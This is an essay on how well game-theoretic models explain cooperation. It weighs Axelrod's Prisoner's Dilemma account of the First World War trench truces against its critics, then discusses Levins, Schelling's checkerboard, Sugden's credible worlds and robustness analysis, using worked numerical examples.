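Some invented numbers make the argument easier to check. Suppose that a day of enemy fire costs a battalion 5 casualties. If the battalion itself shoots to kill, it weakens the enemy enough to avoid 2 casualties in a later battle, but its men have to expose themselves to fire, which costs 1. Counting casualties as losses, its payoffs are:

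| | Enemy holds fire | Enemy shoots |
|---|---|---|
| Battalion holds fire | R = 0 | S = −5 |
| Battalion shoots | T = 2 − 1 = 1 | P = 1 − 5 = −4 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. By the formula for repeated meetings, Tit-for-Tat can sustain a truce if the chance of facing the same enemy for another day is above (1 − 0)/(1 + 4), or one fifth. Units move on in most wars, but in the trenches they faced each other for long periods, and Axelrod thinks this made truces possible.

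### Was it a dilemma at all?

In *Methodology as ideology* (2008), the statistician Andrew Gelman argues that the soldiers were not generally in a Prisoner's Dilemma, repeated or otherwise, because holding fire made them safer immediately. He had made the same argument in his lecture slides *Mathematical vs. statistical models in social science* (2005), where he states that shooting is risky whether or not the other side shoots. In a later article for Good Authority, he adds that commanders had to manipulate the situation to get their men to shoot. He credits the political scientist Joanne Gowa with making the point first, in *Anarchy, egoism, and third images* (1986), a review of Axelrod's book.

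In the table, Gelman's objection means that a battalion suffers more casualties from exposing itself to shoot. If it suffers 3 instead of 1, T falls to −1 and P to −6, while R and S stay the same. The game is now Harmony, and a battalion should hold fire whatever the enemy does. Axelrod and Gelman relied on the same book, and neither had measured how dangerous shooting was or how much it helped in the next battle.

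Gowa quotes a passage in which Ashworth writes that the more bombs, bullets and shells passed between the trenches, the smaller a soldier's chance of avoiding death or injury. This compares mutual restraint with mutual shooting, and R is greater than P in both games, so it can't show which game the soldiers were playing. To find out, we would need to know what happened to a unit that shot at an enemy who was holding fire.

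The two sides may also be talking about different players. Suppose a hundred men do the battalion's shooting. Each runs a 1 per cent risk of becoming a casualty, but his own shooting lowers his risk in the later battle by only 0.002 percentage points, because the benefit is spread over a thousand men. The battalion therefore gains from the shooting even though each man who shoots is worse off for doing so. Axelrod chose the battalion as his player partly because it was small enough to control its men. But if it controlled them by punishing those who would not shoot, the soldiers' payoffs should include those punishments.

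In the comments on a 2010 blog post, *Joanne Gowa scooped me by 22 years*, a reader defended Axelrod by arguing that critics had overlooked repetition. The reader claimed that in a single encounter, soldiers would have done better to shoot and go home to fame and money. The reply was that even in a single encounter, no soldier had an individual reason to risk his life by shooting. Repetition cannot justify using the Prisoner's Dilemma here, because the disagreement is about the payoffs of a single encounter.

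Gelman's version has its own difficulty, because soldiers retaliated. If holding fire was always safer, a unit gained nothing that day by shooting back. It would do so only to discourage the next attack, which is how Axelrod explains retaliation. So there is good evidence that the soldiers practised reciprocity, even if they were not in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### The best evidence for Axelrod

Soldiers on both sides took care to show that they could retaliate. German snipers fired at a spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it, and artillery crews placed a few accurate shots where they did no harm. These displays make sense if a truce depends on the threat of retaliation. About every eight days, a new battalion took over a stretch of trench, and the outgoing men explained the local understandings, so a truce could continue after the soldiers who started it had left.

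Axelrod's strongest evidence is how the truces ended. Headquarters began to order raids, in which ten to two hundred men attacked an enemy trench to kill or capture its defenders. A unit could fake a patrol by presenting a piece of enemy wire as proof, but could not fake a raid because headquarters expected prisoners or casualties. After a raid neither side knew what to expect, and each raid provoked others, so the truces collapsed.

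This is close to the kind of evidence Woodward's test requires, because someone changed a cause and the effect changed as the explanation implied. According to Axelrod, the British command adopted raiding for an unrelated reason, to show its French allies that it was doing its share. If it had ordered raids only where truces were already failing, the sequence would be much weaker evidence for the explanation.

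It is less clear which cause the raids changed. They took away a unit's freedom to hold back, and any explanation in which soldiers hold back because the other side does implies that truces would then fail. Ashworth's history includes such an explanation, without a payoff table. The raids did not make the same units less likely to meet again the next day, so they do not test the condition on repeated meetings.

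The start of the war is more relevant to the role of repeated meetings. Fighting was mobile and very bloody from August 1914, and truces appeared as the lines stopped moving. Axelrod's model implies this pattern, but the soldiers had also gained trenches to shelter in and regular mealtimes.

### What the model leaves out

Northcott and Alexandrova accept that many details of the truces are consistent with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but they do not think this consistency explains much, because the details are also consistent with the law of gravity.

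Retaliation is one example, because Tit-for-Tat answers each defection with one, but Axelrod reports that soldiers commonly returned two or three. If both sides had always answered threefold, one grenade would have brought 3 in reply, then 9, then 27. Axelrod suggests that the side that started an exchange often didn't answer the retaliation, and that many shots missed. That is plausible, but it means the soldiers followed a rule other than Tit-for-Tat, such as answering the other side's breaches harshly but accepting punishment for their own.

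Breaches were also common, although two Tit-for-Tat players would never defect on each other. Ashworth attributes them partly to hotheads whom their comrades could not always restrain, and partly to the different incentives of infantry and artillery. Gunners were harder for the enemy to hit, so they had less reason to keep the peace. Infantrymen therefore persuaded their own gunners to answer shelling by firing at the enemy's infantry, who would then press the enemy's gunners to stop. A two-player game cannot represent these different interests within each side.

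The model also doesn't explain how the truces began, although that was the first of Axelrod's questions. Drawing on Ashworth's history, he attributes the first quiet hours to meals, weather and Christmas, and he never claimed that the payoffs produced them.

The most serious omission is that much of the front had no truce. Writers who cite Ashworth give different figures for how common truces were. Northcott and Alexandrova say that truces existed about a quarter of the time, while Arnold says that they prevailed in a third of all cases. Both cite the same part of Ashworth's book, from page 171. *Christmas Truce*, an article on an activist website, gives Ashworth's estimate as between a third and a half of the line between British and German troops. The figures may differ partly because some count time and others count cases or miles of trench. Anyone who needs an exact figure can check those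 pages of Ashworth.

By any of these figures, at least half of the front had no truce. But opposing units there also faced each other day after day, so the chance of another round must have been well above the one fifth our example requires. Repeated meetings may have been necessary for truces, but they cannot explain why some sectors had truces and others did not.

### Elite units and adjustable payoffs

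Ashworth did find a difference between the sectors. Truces arose overwhelmingly between ordinary units, and elite units rarely took part.

This is easy to add to the model. Suppose elite soldiers value fighting for its own sake, so that a day of shooting is worth an extra 5 to their battalion. T rises from 1 to 6 and P from −4 to 1, while R stays at 0. The battalion now prefers mutual shooting to a truce, which makes the game Deadlock, and it will keep shooting however often the game is repeated. A truce is possible in the model when the bonus is zero and impossible when it is above 4. A modeller who picks the bonus after learning which sectors were quiet can therefore match every sector on the front.

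Arnold objects that this merely adds assumptions to make the model work. We could guess just as well without a model that elite soldiers would obey orders. He argues more generally that the model can include most of the causes Ashworth found, such as empathy with the enemy and loyalty within the unit, only by hiding them in the payoffs. Those payoffs are guesses, whereas historians can find evidence of the causes themselves in the soldiers' letters.

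Axelrod runs into the same problem when he discusses ethics. He describes a German soldier who climbed onto his parapet to apologise for a salvo from the "damned Prussian artillery" and to say he hoped no one was hurt. Axelrod concludes that long cooperation made the two sides care about each other and so changed their payoffs.

If it did, the truces may not have remained a Prisoner's Dilemma for long. In the original table, a battalion that shoots gains 1 and the enemy loses 5. Once its men care about enemy casualties more than a fifth as much as their own, shooting is no longer worthwhile, and the game becomes Harmony. Sympathy might then have sustained a truce, and the threat of retaliation might hardly have mattered. Axelrod's evidence of friendliness therefore weakens his case that reciprocity alone kept the peace, unless someone can show whether friendliness or reciprocity came first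 in a particular sector.

### What would have made the payoffs evidence

A researcher could set the elite bonus without looking at the truces. They could collect letters that soldiers wrote before their unit reached the front, and ask readers who did not know the unit's later record to rate how keen the writers were to fight. The researcher could then use the ratings to predict which units would make truces. Official reputation is a riskier measure, because a unit may have become known as elite by fighting aggressively in the trenches, in which case its reputation cannot explain why it fought that way.

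The regular rotation of troops would allow a stricter test. When a keen unit replaced a reluctant one, the sector and often the enemy stayed the same. If attitudes mattered, truces should have ended at these handovers and returned when a reluctant unit came back. A researcher would have to leave out sectors where headquarters sent its keenest troops because it was planning an attack.

Counting ordinary and elite units would also help. Suppose that truces form only where both sides are ordinary, that the two armies have the same share of ordinary units, and that headquarters places units without regard to which enemy units they face. If half of the units are ordinary, truces are possible on a quarter of the front. For truces to be possible on a third of the front, 58 per cent of units must be ordinary. If unit lists showed that 90 per cent were ordinary, truces would have been possible on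 81 per cent of the front, and elite status could not explain most of the missing truces.

Historians already have some suitable records, including British war diaries. Richard Grayson's study of these diaries, described in Goldsmiths, University of London's *Tommies spent majority of time away from front-line*, found that infantry spent at most 47 per cent of their days at the front or fighting and engaged the enemy directly on one day in five. So they may have spent up to 27 per cent of their days at the front without direct fighting. Many of those days were probably quiet because nobody had a reason to attack. A researcher would therefore need signs of deliberate restraint, such as shells that always landed in the same empty field, before counting a quiet day as a truce.

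### An illustration that readers took as proof

One defence of Axelrod is that he and Ashworth were answering different questions. Biologists distinguish the evolutionary reason for a trait from the mechanism that produces it in an individual. Similarly, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma may give the general reason for the truces, while Ashworth gives the local mechanisms. Arnold accepts the distinction but replies that a general explanation also needs evidence, and that it remains highly doubtful whether anyone can identify Axelrod's game in the historical record. In *How Models Fail* (2015), he notes that even game theorists have disputed whether the trenches were a Prisoner's Dilemma.

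The model might also be defended for drawing attention to reciprocity. Northcott and Alexandrova reply that the soldiers already understood it. One soldier wrote a story in which the British command orders a raid to obtain a prisoner or a corpse. A British soldier visits the German trench and offers money and a stray dog for a volunteer. The Germans refuse, but offer the body of a dead comrade if the British will call off the raid and bury him decently. The soldier who wrote the story clearly understood both the bargain and the threat that raids posed to it.

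In his later memoir, *A Passion for Cooperation*, Axelrod recalls that he thought of the trenches as a good illustration and did not expect them to convince anyone, because he had picked the case from a huge number of possible historical events. Many readers still took it as compelling evidence. Axelrod had encouraged that reading in his 1984 book, where he gave explaining the truces as the main goal of the chapter.

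How he chose the case matters because almost any simple game will fit some of the thousands of episodes in military history. A better test would start with a rule for choosing cases, such as including every front that stayed still for at least three months. The researcher would record how long opposing units faced each other and only then look for truces.

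## Decide what a model without field evidence is good for

Arnold complains that hardly any simulations of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma have explained a particular real-world case of cooperation. Modellers often reply that they never aimed to explain particular cases, and that we can still learn something from a simple or even contrived model, which is sometimes true.

### The case for leaving almost everything out

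Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, considers a biological model that leaves nothing out. It might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, many of which would take a lifetime each. The computers of the time could not have solved the equations, and a solution would have been too complicated for anyone to understand. Computers have improved since, but the measurements would still take too long and the solution would still be too complicated.

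Levins concluded that no model can be as general, as realistic and as precise as possible all at once, so modellers have to choose what to give up:

| Gives up | Example |
|---|---|
| Generality | Fishery models that make exact forecasts for particular stocks |
| Realism | Predator–prey equations that ignore time lags |
| Precision | Levins's own models, which predict only that one quantity will be larger than another |

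How much a modeller can safely leave out depends on the question. Early population geneticists wanted to know whether weak natural selection could account for evolution. They assumed a constant environment, although they knew environments change. In the simplest model, a gene that gives its carriers a 1 per cent advantage takes about 920 generations to spread from 1 to 99 per cent of a population. With a 0.1 per cent advantage it takes about 9,200. If the advantage varied between those values, the time would fall in between, so including the variation would have complicated the model without changing the conclusion.

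Wilberg appealed to Levins's work to defend his simple models, but Levins's trade-off between generality, realism and precision does not excuse every simple model. In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) explains that he never claimed the three could not increase together. A poor model can improve in all three respects, and modellers have to choose between them only once the model is good. The Harmony model of cooperation is far from that point. Replacing its payoffs with a Prisoner's Dilemma and a chance of another round makes it more realistic, more precise about when to expect cooperation, and more general, since it then covers populations that fail to cooperate as well as those that succeed.

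### Refuting a claim that something is impossible

A single counterexample, even a contrived one, refutes a claim that something is impossible. One such claim is that self-interested strangers can't sustain cooperation if either can walk away at any time, because cheats will take what they can and move on.

Rudolf Schüßler published such a model in 1997, and Arnold describes a simplified version. Defectors always defect, and leave when their partner retaliates. Cooperators leave as soon as their partner defects. Players without a partner are matched at random with others who have none.

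We can work out an example with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Suppose that two cooperators stay together for ten rounds on average before chance separates them, and that any partnership with a defector in it ends after one round:

| Defectors in the population | Defectors among players seeking a partner | Cooperator's average per round | Defector's average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 2.8 | 3.4 |
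| 25% | 60% | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 76% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 96% | 0.8 | 1.2 |

When a quarter of the population defects, most cooperators already have a partner, so most players looking for one are defectors, and they keep meeting each other. If the share of defectors rises above a quarter, they earn less than cooperators, and if it falls below, they earn more. As long as cooperators start above about 11 per cent, the population settles at about three quarters cooperators.

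Schüßler thought his simulation should cast doubt on a classic sociological assumption, which he attributed to Émile Durkheim and Talcott Parsons, that a society of rational egoists cannot sustain cooperation. Arnold replies that a sociologist could accept the simulation's results and still doubt that human beings, with their particular psychology, could behave as the simulated players do. Schüßler's counterexample works only against someone who thinks that self-interest alone makes cooperation impossible.

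Arnold argues that what is logically possible may not be possible in the real world. A simulation proves that its assumptions can produce cooperation without contradiction. It remains a how-possibly explanation of real cooperation until someone finds evidence for it. The explanation could be wrong because people can't behave as the model requires, because its conditions don't hold anywhere, or because something else produced the cooperation.

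### Three ways for a bare possibility to be useful

Arnold thinks that proving a mere logical possibility is still worthwhile if it meets any one of three conditions.

A model without field evidence may reveal something unexpected. In the early 1960s the meteorologist Edward Lorenz found that tiny changes in the starting values of some simple systems of equations could lead to completely different outcomes. Few people had noticed that this was possible, so the discovery mattered whether or not his equations described the weather well. But Arnold warns that a modeller who can change anything can easily produce surprises. If lasting partnerships do well in one simulation but not in another with different rules, the difference is hardly a discovery.

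A model without field evidence may supply the missing part of the best available explanation. Gregor Mendel crossed peas that had round seeds with peas that had wrinkled seeds. All the offspring had round seeds, but in the next generation about one plant in four had wrinkled seeds. Mendel could explain this if each plant carried two hereditary factors for seed shape, passed on one at random, and had wrinkled seeds only if both its factors were for wrinkled seeds. If two traits are inherited this way independently of each other, their four combinations should appear in the ratio 9:3:3:1, and they did. Nobody could observe the factors, but no other explanation was as simple and produced the same ratios. Models of cooperation rarely have this advantage, because it is usually easy to build several that produce the same behaviour.

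Finally, researchers may be able to trace the model's mechanism in the real world. Arnold requires that they be able to check the model's starting conditions and have reason to think its unrealistic assumptions don't affect the result.

### Schelling's checkerboard

Arnold's example of a simple model that succeeds is about housing rather than cooperation. The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to understand why black and white Americans lived in sharply separate neighbourhoods. *Credible Worlds* (Sugden, 2000) describes how Schelling invited readers to put dimes and pennies on a board of 64 squares, leaving some empty. Readers leave a coin where it is if, for example, at least a third of its neighbours, including diagonal ones, are of its own kind. Otherwise they move it to the nearest empty square that meets this condition. Sharply segregated areas usually form, and Sugden got the same result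 on a computer.

A small example shows how this can start even when every coin is content with twice as many neighbours of the other kind as of its own. If dimes and pennies alternate across the board, every coin is content, since even a coin in a corner has one neighbour in three of its own kind. Replacing the dime diagonally next to one corner with a penny leaves the corner dime with no dimes beside it, and two other dimes on the edges of the board with only one neighbour in five of their own kind. If all three move to empty squares elsewhere, the nine squares in that corner, which used to hold five dimes and four pennies, hold one dime and five pennies.

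Arnold accepts this model for two reasons. It refutes the natural assumption that segregation must result from a strong dislike of living near other groups. It also describes a real possibility, because researchers can ask people how many neighbours of their own group they want, and the result does not depend much on the exact answer or on the square grid.

To explain segregation in a real city, a researcher would still have to rule out other causes, such as racism or differences in income and house prices. There is also evidence that the speed at which a neighbourhood is changing affects people's decisions to move more than its current mix does. So Schelling's mechanism may be only one of several causes in that city, or may not operate there at all.

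The Harmony model does worse on all of Arnold's conditions. Nobody is surprised that a behaviour spreads when it benefits whoever does it. The model also competes with many other explanations, including kinship, reputation and repeated meetings. It could meet the condition about tracing a mechanism if field workers showed, for example, that a meerkat on guard is safer than one that is feeding, whatever the other meerkats do. But the field work would then supply most of the explanation.

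### Credible worlds

Sugden gives simple models a more generous defence. He argues that a model like Schelling's describes an imaginary city rather than a simplified copy of a real one, because no one could produce a checkerboard by removing details from Norwich. If we found segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit, we would expect to find it in Cleveland too. Sugden suggests that an imaginary city, if it is credible enough, can support a similar inference about real ones.

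He calls a model credible if it describes how the world could be, as a realistic novel does. Its assumptions should fit together and agree with what we know about causes. If a model's agents are brilliant at one task and clumsy at another for no apparent reason, readers may suspect that the modeller has "cobbled together" the assumptions to get a result chosen in advance.

He sets out three kinds of argument that could take us from a model to the world. In each, a cause produces an effect in the model:

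| What we observe in the world | What we infer |
|---|---|
| The cause and the effect | The cause produces the effect there too |
| The cause | The effect will occur |
| The effect | The cause is present |

An argument from the effect alone is much too weak to support a model of cooperation. Harmony payoffs, kinship and repeated meetings all produce cooperation in models, so observing cooperation would support all of them equally. The other two kinds of argument require independent evidence of the cause, such as a survey of what residents want from their neighbours. Without such evidence, a credible model is only one of many plausible accounts of cooperation.

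Some philosophers, including Emrah Aydinonat and Till Grüne-Yanoff, think Schelling offered only a potential explanation of segregation. Sugden (2023) answers in *Good and bad justifications of analytical modelling* that even a potential explanation has to be one that might be true, so that it is worth investigating.

Sugden contrasts this with a habit he attributes to some economic theorists. They present a model as an explanation, call it a mere "proof of concept" if an audience raises awkward evidence, and then call it an explanation again elsewhere. Sugden considers this bad faith, and says it also wastes other people's work. His example is the finding, first seen in surveys, that people demand more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. Sugden and other behavioural economists took this to mean that people treat losses differently from gains. Defenders of standard theory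 suggested ways to reconcile the finding with their assumptions, and experimenters ran new studies to test those suggestions. Such tests are pointless if the people who made a suggestion never thought it was likely.

A modeller can avoid the problem by stating in advance whether a model supports a claim that something could happen or a claim about why it did, because the two need different evidence.

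### What a family of models can do

Levins thought modellers should judge models in groups. Petri Ylikoski and Emrah Aydinonat argued in 2014 that this is also the best way to understand Schelling's contribution. The checkerboard and its many variants give researchers a menu of possible explanations, which helps them work out what to look for in a particular city.

Models of cooperation can help in the same way. Suppose fishers in the harbour mend each other's nets, and we have three possible explanations. Each implies something different about what would happen if the harbour changed how it pairs people:

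| Change | If like meets like | If partners meet repeatedly | If mending benefits the mender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners assigned by lot and kept for years | Cooperation ends | Cooperation can last | Cooperation lasts |
| A new partner by lot every day | Cooperation ends | Cooperation ends | Cooperation lasts |

The Harmony model can't explain the cooperation by itself, but it is still useful here. Including it reminds researchers to check whether there was ever a dilemma, and its prediction differs from those of the other models.

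Levins also used groups of models to decide which results to trust. If several models shared one biological assumption but made different simplifications, and all led to the same result, he called that result a robust theorem.

His example of a fragile result is the claim that species that can multiply faster have smaller populations on average. It follows from a standard growth equation, in which a species that recovers quickly from low numbers also crashes quickly when there are too many. Adding predators can reverse the result. If an environment has room for 100 animals and predators remove them at a rate of 0.1, a population with a growth rate of 0.2 settles at 50, while one with a growth rate of 0.5 settles at 80.

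### Is robustness evidence?

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that comparing models with each other does not collect evidence about the world. If we know that one of the models is true, a result they all share must be true too. But if every model is false, it isn't clear why their agreement should support the result, since they may agree only because they share a mistake.

The condition b/c > k shows why this is a serious worry. A modeller who derived it for many networks, but always with the same update rule, could conclude that it was robust without discovering that under another rule selection does not favour cooperation at all.

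Michael Weisberg argued in *Robustness Analysis* (2006) that a robust theorem can be confirmed to some degree without direct evidence. On his account, the theorem is a conditional statement that a certain result will follow if a certain causal structure is present and nothing interferes. Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni argued in 2010 that changing the assumptions made only for convenience can increase our confidence that a result comes from the important assumptions. According to *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation*, they grant that this is "not a straightforward confirmation procedure". Anya Plutynski, in *Strategies of model building in population genetics*, calls robustness analysis a tool for "something near enough" to confirmation.

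These positions are easier to reconcile if we distinguish between showing that a result follows from an assumption and showing that the assumption is true. The success of cooperators under Harmony payoffs is a very robust result, but it gives no reason to think that a real population has those payoffs. A modeller can check robustness to find out which assumption is responsible for a result, and so which one most needs evidence.

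Modellers also have to say under which changes to the model a result still holds. In 1998 Justin D'Arms, Robert Batterman and Krzysztof Górny examined Brian Skyrms's explanation of fairness, which used a game of dividing ten slices of cake. They argued that an evolutionary explanation of justice has to be robust and also has to represent the situations that matter. They found that Skyrms's result held up under some changes but less well under others.

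Assortment favours equal division in that game, but unequal division can also be stable. Suppose a third of players demand six slices and the rest demand four. If players meet at random, both types average four slices, while a newcomer who demands five averages only 3.3. If greedy players could avoid each other, they would average more than four. To explain why people value equal shares, a researcher therefore needs evidence about who met whom, not just a demonstration that a little assortment of the right kind would produce fairness.

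### Insight, and what it leads to

People who stop claiming that a model explains something often say that it still gives insight. Northcott and Alexandrova reply that insight without explanation has no value of its own, except perhaps as an aid to finding explanations. They accept that the Prisoner's Dilemma has sometimes helped in this way, for example by inspiring better accounts of how entrepreneurs and investors deal with each other.

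They add that a heuristic can do harm. For example, they think the Prisoner's Dilemma drew attention away from how the trench truces began and why most of the front had none. They also count almost 16,000 articles about the game since 1960, and doubt that the few explanations these produced were worth the effort.

This is a fair standard, because readers can check whether a model led anyone to a discovery. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma meets it reasonably well in the blue jay experiments. The model gave experimenters a reason to vary the partner's strategy and the timing of the food separately, and by doing so they found out what stable cooperation required. A model that only leads to further variants of itself does much worse. Levins similarly thought that a model is validated by generating good testable hypotheses about important problems.

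### When tuning the payoffs is the job

Levins lists modifying nature as a separate goal from understanding or predicting it. Someone who wants to bring about cooperation has good reason to choose payoffs that favour it. Northcott and Alexandrova mention one success of this kind. Models of rational choice seem to have been a useful guide in designing the auctions in which governments sell the rights to use radio frequencies.

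Suppose the harbour's fishers play a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and nobody mends anyone else's nets. The harbourmaster decides to fine those who don't help, but will catch them only 40 per cent of the time. The fine has to be above 2.5 for the average penalty to exceed the 1 that a fisher saves by not helping. With a fine of 3, the average payoffs become T = 1.8, R = 2, P = −1.2 and S = −1. These are Harmony payoffs, and the harbourmaster isn't assuming the answer, because the fine was meant to produce them. Wilberg's Harmony model is useful here because it specifies what the scheme has to achieve.

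The harbourmaster still has to find out whether the fine works. Fishers may hide what they do, or treat the fine as a fee that entitles them not to help. Enforcement also costs money. If everyone helps and inspections cost each fisher 0.5, each ends up with 1.5 instead of nothing. If inspections cost each fisher 2.5, each ends up 0.5 worse off than before, even though everyone helps. In the experiments by Alsobay and colleagues, punishment on average raised contributions but lowered the group's earnings.

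The harbourmaster could judge the scheme by introducing it in some harbours chosen at random and comparing their total earnings with those of the others. If helping increased only where there were fines, that would be good evidence that the fines caused the increase. But it would not explain why fishers in another harbour had been mending each other's nets for generations without fines.
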